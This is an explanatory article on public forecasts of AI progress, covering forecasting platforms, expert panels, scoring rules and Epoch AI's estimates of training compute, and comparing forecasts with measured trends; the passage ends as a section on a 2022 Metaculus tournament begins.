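# Public forecasts of AI progress and how they compare with measured trends in compute and capability

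## How forecasts and measurements of AI progress are made

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) give probabilities, quantities or dates for future events, such as the chance that a company will train a model of a given size by a given day, the best score any system will reach on a mathematics test in 2030, or the year in which machines will match people at most work. Since the mid-2010s, several websites, markets and research institutes have collected such forecasts in public and published the combined results. Other organisations test how well existing AI systems perform and estimate how much computation went into training each notable one. This training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Forecasters consult these measurements before they answer a question, and its organisers often use the same datasets later to judge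 the forecasts.

### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Metaculus is a forecasting website that collects many people's predictions on precisely worded questions and publishes a combined forecast. Anyone can register, give a probability for a yes-or-no question or a range for a numerical one, and revise the answer until the question closes. Metaculus defines the combined forecast, called the community prediction, as a recency-weighted median, which is the middle forecast when newer forecasts count for more. Older studies of the site's record also use the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with better track records.

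Most Metaculus users forecast without pay and compete for medals and leaderboard places, though some tournaments offer money. The site also has a small group of Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track record and how clearly they explain their reasoning. Its peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question, so nobody gains by picking easy questions. A good peer score shows only that someone did better than the other users, who may all have erred in the same direction.

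Prediction markets such as Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi combine forecasts through a price instead of a median. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely will buy at 60 cents and sell at 80, and the price at which trading settles serves as the market's probability. Manifold's users trade in play money, Polymarket's in cryptocurrency, and Kalshi's in dollars on an exchange under US federal regulation. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) contrast markets, where performance is measured by earnings, with "prediction polls", where organisers ask people for probabilities and score their accuracy. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared the two systems using small crowds of elite forecasters. Their markets used an automated dealer that always quotes a price, so people can trade even on obscure questions with few traders.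 Contracts on distant AI milestones can tie up traders' money for years, so their prices may drift away from what traders believe.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the US research organisation RAND, pools predictions from RAND analysts and an outside community to support policy work. It also ranks its forecasters. According to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI development, the all-time leader is Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. People who do well on these sites also publish forecasts that other forecasters read, so agreement between two platforms is weaker evidence than it seems.

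### The expert panels: XPT and LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, recruits its forecasters rather than letting anyone take part. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions was associated with particular views about the long run.

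Eighty of the participants were experts, but only 32 of those were AI experts. The institute recruited the experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise. So few AI experts answered some questions about the inputs to AI that the institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (2023) merged them with experts in other fields. The "XPT expert" forecasts of AI spending may therefore include answers from people who are not AI experts.

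The other 89 participants were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a competition that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2011. Others earned it through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both the competition and the site concentrated on geopolitics. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI, but the resolved questions provide a way to test this.

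In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched publicly that November and plans to run through 2028. Panellists receive five or six questions a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that panellists were recruited from a list of about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Of these, 280 took part, and the panel added others through referrals and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

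LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and pays members of the public $8 per survey. It also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

A panel of volunteers can differ from the population it is meant to represent. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both gaps and found that the aggregate results hardly changed, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as a prior enthusiasm for forecasting AI. The panel's funding is also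 connected to concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a grant of $1,071,000 over two years under the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI.

### The measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a database of AI models that gives each model's developer, release date and, where possible, training compute. Developers rarely disclose training compute for their largest models, so many of these figures are estimates. The database is also used for purposes other than forecasting compute. Murphy and colleagues used it to define a "top AI lab" as any of the ten developers behind the 20 models with the most training compute, which helped determine how they weighted their panel.

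Measuring capability is harder because AI systems outgrow their tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, stops distinguishing between systems once the best of them answer nearly everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

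expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and *a* the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from models' actual scores. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but a chain of other models and benchmarks links them, so both can be placed on one scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as with chess ratings, so the difference between two scores is meaningful but their ratio is not.

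METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. It records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself takes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Both figures depend on the choice of tasks, and the set cannot measure the horizon of a model that completes nearly all of them.

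### One question from wording to resolution

In the first LEAP survey, panellists forecast the highest percentage accuracy that any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is an Epoch AI benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, which typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. As a starting point, panellists saw the best result as of 16 April 2025, which was 19% by OpenAI's o4-mini. The question excluded a harder fourth tier that Epoch AI was then adding, so later additions to the test could not change what the panel was forecasting.

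Each panellist gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each date. The 25th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the result has a one-in-four chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues then took the median of each percentile across the panel. For the end of 2030, the experts' central estimate was 75%, and the most cautious quarter of them expected 60% or less.

Resolving a question means deciding how it turned out, under rules written in advance. This question resolves to the score that Epoch AI reports. If Epoch AI alters the original problems, the institute will commission a run on the April 2025 version. If nobody reports scores because the benchmark has become too easy, at least three specialists from outside the panel will advise on the answer. If a model turns out to have seen the problems in training, the organisers may adjust or discard its result.

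Other questions are annulled before they can be resolved. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2025. Thirty-two people forecast, and the community prediction stood at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, so nobody gained or lost by it. This was probably because President Trump had that day revoked the executive order requiring developers to report training runs of that size. The question depended on a government's judgement about a model, and the revocation removed the legal basis for making it.

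Problems with a question's wording can also go unnoticed at first. LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress", at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI's development. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of the results presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose an option gives the same answer as someone who only thinks 23% is the most likely share. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question too, because it was long and complex. The institute maintained that its main findings stood, but it corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

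### Scores, calibration and baselines

Meteorologists developed the standard tools for judging probabilities. As Witkowski (2021) recounts, proper scoring rules date from the 1950s and had two purposes: to compare forecasters and to give them a reason to report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

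The sum runs over N questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. The incentive to be honest weakens when only the top few forecasters win a prize. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the best performers can tempt people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

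For quantities and dates the usual counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the value that occurred:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and the second term equals 1 for values of x at or above y and 0 below it. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a benchmark score will be 70, while another gives 60 and 80 a 50% chance each. If the result is 80, the first forecaster scores 10 and the second scores 0.5² × 20 = 5, because F is 0.5 across the 20 points between 60 and 80. If the result is 70, the first scores a perfect 0 and the second still scores 5. The CRPS is in the units of the question, such as points, dollars or days, so scores from different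 questions need rescaling before they can be averaged.

LEAP collects three percentiles instead of a full distribution and scores them with a related rule that penalises misses unevenly. If a forecaster gives 60 as the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 for a result of 50 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for a result of 70. The penalty is larger for the result below 60 because the forecaster should expect such results only a quarter of the time.

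Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without much skill. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No, so a person who answered 30% to every question without reading any would be well calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. An average score of 0.20 on such questions is only slightly better, so it is very weak evidence of skill.

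That rule of always answering 30% is an example of a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT's participants with one baseline that assumed no change and another that extended the existing trend. The choice of baseline matters a lot in a field that grows quickly. Suppose a quantity has doubled from 5 to 10 in a year, a forecaster predicts 14 for the next year, and the result is 18. Her forecast is off by 4. A baseline of no change predicts 10 and is off by 8, while a baseline of another doubling predicts 20 and is off by 2, so she beats the first and loses to the second.

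### What a median can and cannot correct

The median of a group's forecasts is at least as accurate as half or more of the individual forecasts, because at least half of them are either equal to the median or on the other side of it from the result. For example, if five people forecast benchmark scores of 50, 60, 65, 75 and 90, the median is 65. If the result is 80, the median misses by 15 points, and the forecasts of 50 and 60 miss by more. The people who beat the median vary from question to question, and few stay ahead of it for long. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, and Metaculus reports that its community prediction has ranked in the top ten of its leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

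Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average of a group's forecasts never scores worse than its members do on average. If two people give 60% and 90% to an event that happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, for an average of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The improvement equals the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more.

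All this works by cancelling random error, the scatter of judgements around whatever the group as a whole believes. There is plenty of it to cancel. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision-making* points out that expert judgements in law, finance and geopolitics vary a lot even on identical cases. Bias is an error in one direction that the group shares, and no amount of averaging removes it. For the average of n forecasts whose random errors are independent,

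expected squared error = bias² + (variance of individual errors) / n

If forecasters share a bias of 10 points and their individual errors scatter around it by 20, a single forecaster typically misses by about 22 points and the average of a hundred forecasters misses by about 10. Adding a thousand more forecasters would barely help. AI forecasters are likely to share errors because they read the same news and often see the same background figures beside the question.

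Bias can be detected only across many questions. If errors are random, results should fall above the median forecast about as often as below it, so if nearly all of them fall on one side, the crowd was probably biased. The questions also need to be reasonably independent. One unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once, and those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Metaculus gave some questions less weight in a forecasting tournament for AI programs because of this kind of overlap.

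### Inputs, capabilities and loosely defined dates

Input questions concern the training compute, spending, chips and data centres that go into AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and a deadline of 1 June 2027, and cites Epoch AI's estimates as background. In December 2025, a forecaster's page in the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed the consensus as 81% for a US organisation and 55% for one elsewhere, which can add up to more than 100% because both events may happen. LEAP has also asked about inputs, including the building of very large data centres, in the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Inputs depend on budgets and construction plans that firms often set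 years ahead, which gives forecasters a solid basis for extrapolation. They are harder to measure, however, and the number that decides a question may itself be an estimate.

Capability questions, such as the FrontierMath question, are about what AI systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a 2026 survey that included METR's time horizon. The answer is usually a published score, so these questions tend to be easy to resolve. Forecasters have to account for the possibility of abrupt progress on a single benchmark and for the 100% limit on scores, which applies however fast the systems improve.

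The same 2026 survey included a question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI roughly means a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. This definition is too loose to settle a forecast, so organisers have to choose a test or a judge. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which can be clearly resolved but depends on one man's opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give dates decades apart if they define AGI differently. The report also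 notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and this will remain true of AGI dates in the 2040s for a long time.

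## Training compute: how it is estimated, how fast it has grown and how it settles questions

Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute in two main ways. It can calculate how much arithmetic the model's design and training data required, or how much the developer's chips could have done in the time they ran. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* explains that both methods follow a 2018 OpenAI analysis.

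### Counting operations

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, which are called parameters. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters every time, performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes two operations forwards and four backwards:

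training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs* uses it as an example, estimating its training compute as 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the parameters in the active parts. If training goes through the same data several times, each pass adds to the compute total.

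The shortcut can also be off for small models. *Estimation* includes a full count for the network in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token for the forward pass. Multiplying that by the 7.5 billion training tokens (300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each), and by three to include the backward pass, gives about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, because looking up an entry requires no arithmetic.

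### Counting chips

When a developer describes its hardware, the calculation needs nothing about the model itself:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI says 30–50% is typical for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models.

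OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its image-generating model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation,

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI did not report the utilisation or the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company was training the model in 2020. If utilisation was 50%, the estimate rises to 1.35 × 10^22. The number format can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers said only that they had used one V100 for a week, Epoch AI estimates that the unreported number format could change the result by a factor of four. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

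### Estimates from test scores, and the usual uncertainty

When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

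Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute figures for some models and then estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, because the extra computation in those steps raises their scores. Estimates made this way also cannot be used to show that compute predicts benchmark scores, since they are derived from those scores.

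Each entry in the database has a confidence rating that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The rating reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameter count and dataset size), so the compute estimate may be more certain than the rating implies.

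These intervals are wide. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and relies on secondhand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long. *Estimation* uses it as an example of a Speculative entry, although Epoch AI rated it Likely in a table from August 2026. Even Likely, the narrower of the two ratings, covers a range from 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

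### The measured series

The table below compares estimates from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP with the ones it was publishing in August 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | Release | Mid-2025 estimate (FLOP) | August 2026 estimate (FLOP) | August 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely |
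| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | none | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | none | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |

Most of the revisions are small compared with the stated uncertainty. The exception is GPT-4.5, whose estimate rose sixfold. The earlier figure appears to have been estimated from benchmark scores. If the later figure is right, the error was larger than in nearly all of Epoch AI's tests of that method. Epoch AI also dropped its estimate for Claude Opus 4.

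Estimated training compute rose 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or nearly fourfold a year. Two models are a poor basis for a growth rate, so Epoch AI fits trends to many. Its *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. For the largest language models since 2020, its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year (90% interval 4 to 6), which means doubling every 5.2 months.

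Estimates of growth in training compute depend on the period and models chosen. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that compute for leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which would be more than elevenfold growth a year. A 2022 study of a broader set of models found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Even small differences in the annual rate compound quickly. After three years, fourfold annual growth gives 64 times the starting compute, while fivefold growth gives 125 times.

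This growth comes from longer training runs as well as larger and faster machines. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in leading models' training compute at 4.8 times a year. For 19 models with known training times, it also calculates how much compute the same hardware could have delivered in a full year, which it treats as a soft upper limit. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, so the machines' computing power must have grown more slowly than training compute.

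Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer that trains one model for years would finish with an outdated design. Epoch AI suggests that compute growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers add chips faster. The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute has. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to *Trends in AI*. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

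The series has few estimates for 2026. Epoch AI's August table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models released that year. It does have figures for some models whose parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI still named in September 2026 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists no new training compute estimates for the period from 30 October to 18 November 2026.

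If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every 5.2 months after Grok 4, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP around December 2025 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. No published estimate shows whether it did, so the fivefold annual growth since 2020 is weak evidence about what the leading companies did in 2026.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. The AI publication Transformer calculated in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4's and about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5's.

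Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases its explanation on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training shapes how it answers and increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up reinforcement learning, which produced reasoning models.

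Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $2 million on post-training with the new techniques could bring a model that cost $20 million to pre-train up to the level of one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train without them. Epoch AI says that the estimate is rough and based on limited data, and that the saving varies by benchmark.

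The new methods let OpenAI make a better model with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs carefully prepared problems and a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding performance as a disaster. This account is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company.

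The compute comparison is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and match their ratings, there is about a one-in-four chance that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5. The mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 would have put the two models almost level. Epoch AI considers it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 used more, which is a stronger claim than the ratings alone support.

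Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, since post-training would soon become too large a share of the budget to keep growing so quickly. By November 2026 Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of that generation, but had not listed a compute estimate that would show whether the prediction was right.

### What the term now leaves out

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes compute usage as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which leaves out failed runs, small experiments and unreleased models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final runs with total research spending on compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that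 disclosed their spending in stock market filings, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending, and final runs tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of the operations may be higher.

OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who expected OpenAI to devote more compute to each new generation could have been right and still have overestimated the training compute listed for GPT-5 in the database.

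Reinforcement learning makes the final run harder to measure because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. By the counting rule above, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six more. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and what fraction it learned from, and developers seldom publish either number. Estimates based on chip counts are also harder to make, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on the chips they studied and a much lower rate for reinforcement learning. Applying the usual 30–50% to a run made up largely of reinforcement learning would overestimate the compute.

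Synthetic data makes it unclear what to count as a model's training compute. A smaller model trained on text written by a larger one benefits from the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch AI includes the training of a base model when a developer builds directly on it, but leaves open whether to include the training of a model that only supplied data.

Training compute excludes inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. But a reasoning model can score higher by using more compute for inference, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently. This weakens the link between training compute and ability, however accurately training compute is measured.

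### How the estimates settle forecasting questions

To settle its question on a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the RAND Forecasting Initiative will first look for a statement by the developer. Without one, it will use Epoch AI's estimate, and if a model comes out with no compute information, it will wait for Epoch AI to produce an estimate. If there are no developer statements and Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates, it will consult experts or other research organisations.

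The rules don't take Epoch AI's confidence ratings into account. If Epoch AI put a model at 1.1 × 10^27 and rated the estimate Speculative, the question would resolve Yes, even though the chance that the true figure exceeded the threshold would be little better than even. This spares the organisers from arguing about evidence, but people then have to forecast what Epoch AI will publish as much as what developers will do.

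Another rule voids the question if new information shows that a model published before forecasting opened on 17 September 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, would meet this condition if Epoch AI doubled its estimate of the model's training compute. Epoch AI has already raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 by a factor of six, from below 10^26 FLOP to well above it, so a question about that threshold could have had different answers in 2025 and 2026.

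A smaller gap in the instructions for searching the database is that they leave out models built jointly by American and foreign organisations. A model counts as US only if its country field is exactly "United States of America", and as non-US only if the field does not include the United States.

In December 2025 the question's forecasters gave a non-US organisation a 55% chance, which is hard to derive from the database. Epoch AI's estimates include 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, from China's Zhipu AI, and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, from France. If compute grew fivefold each year, it would take about two years to get from the higher figure to 10^27. The forecasters may have expected a sudden jump, or a training run that nobody had yet disclosed.

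The annulled Metaculus question about a 10^26 FLOP model relied on the US government to settle it. Developers had to report training runs of that size to the government, so it could have seen figures that the public could not.

Four weeks after Metaculus annulled the question, xAI released Grok 3. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it was the first model in the database with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. If the question had relied on Epoch AI instead, it would have resolved Yes in 2025, and the community prediction of 90% would have scored well. Because the question was annulled, forecasters who had correctly expected a model of that size got no credit.

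### When developers stop disclosing

The RAND question's rules do not clearly cover what happens if Epoch AI keeps publishing estimates for some models but not for those that could settle the question. The organisers would wait for an estimate, and the experts would have no clear role, since they step in only if Epoch AI stops providing estimates. If the deadline passed without one, the organisers would have to keep waiting, resolve the question as No or use their own judgement. Resolving it as No would treat the lack of an estimate as evidence that no company had crossed the threshold.

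The physical capacity for a training run of more than 10^27 operations exists. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a data centre equivalent to 1.5 million H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about 20 days. But its owner may divide the chips among several training runs or use them to serve customers, so the data centre's size shows only that such a run is possible.

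In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Companies cannot easily hide chip purchases and data centres, so these estimates may continue after estimates for individual models stop. They could help rule out a very large training run by a company with too few chips, but they cannot show how a company with plenty of chips divided its computing among models.

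Missing information also affects counts of models. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold. If the list had settled a forecasting question, a forecast of 45 models would have scored worse than a forecast of 33, even though it might have been closer to the true number. Compute figures were often missing even before the latest period of secrecy. The database had compute estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it listed for 2023.

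Measurement may also change while a long-running question is open. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 and is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2030. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the estimate for Grok 4 is about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. Resolving the question will require a figure for the largest training run of the decade, which could well belong to a company that publishes nothing about it.

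### Why the forecasts and the data are not independent

The RAND question's background cites Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, half the threshold. Epoch AI recommends using its estimated growth rate of four to five times a year as a baseline for expected future compute, before allowing for bottlenecks or accelerations. It also projects how many models will cross various thresholds. For these projections, it asked 13 of its staff in March 2025 to predict investment in the largest training run and the number of models near the frontier.

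Using the same published estimates to make and judge forecasts is mostly sensible, since a forecaster who ignored the best available data would do worse. But an error in the estimates can then affect both the forecast and the result used to judge it. Suppose that xAI really used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, half of Epoch AI's estimate. A forecaster starts from the published figure of 5 × 10^26, assumes fivefold growth and predicts 2.5 × 10^27 for the largest run a year later. If the true figure is then 1.25 × 10^27 and Epoch AI again overestimates it by a factor of two, the forecast will appear exactly right even though it is twice the true amount.

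A constant error like this distorts growth rates less, because it scales the starting and finishing figures equally and cancels out when one is divided by the other. But it can change the answer to a threshold question. If an estimate is twice the true figure, a question that should resolve No can resolve Yes, and forecasters who relied on the same estimates would appear well informed. Only a figure from outside the database, such as a developer's own disclosure, could reveal the mistake.

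## Forecasts of compute compared with what was measured

The main public forecasts made in 2022 of training compute for 2023 to 2025 were several times too low, even though training compute should be one of the easier things to forecast in AI. By 2022 it had grown exponentially for more than a decade, and anyone could look up published estimates before answering. The same forecasters overestimated the speed of the fastest supercomputer, so a general tendency to underestimate computers cannot explain the errors.

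### The Our World in Data tournament

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, paid Metaculus to forecast 30 statistics from Our World in Data, an online publisher of long-run data. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* reported the results in February 2023. Forecasters gave values for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Nearly 20 Pro Forecasters took part, with at least ten answering each of their 20 questions. The public version drew an average of 19 people per question. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 forecasts and another $8,000 for accuracy on the 2025 forecasts. For the later years it paid only for good comments.

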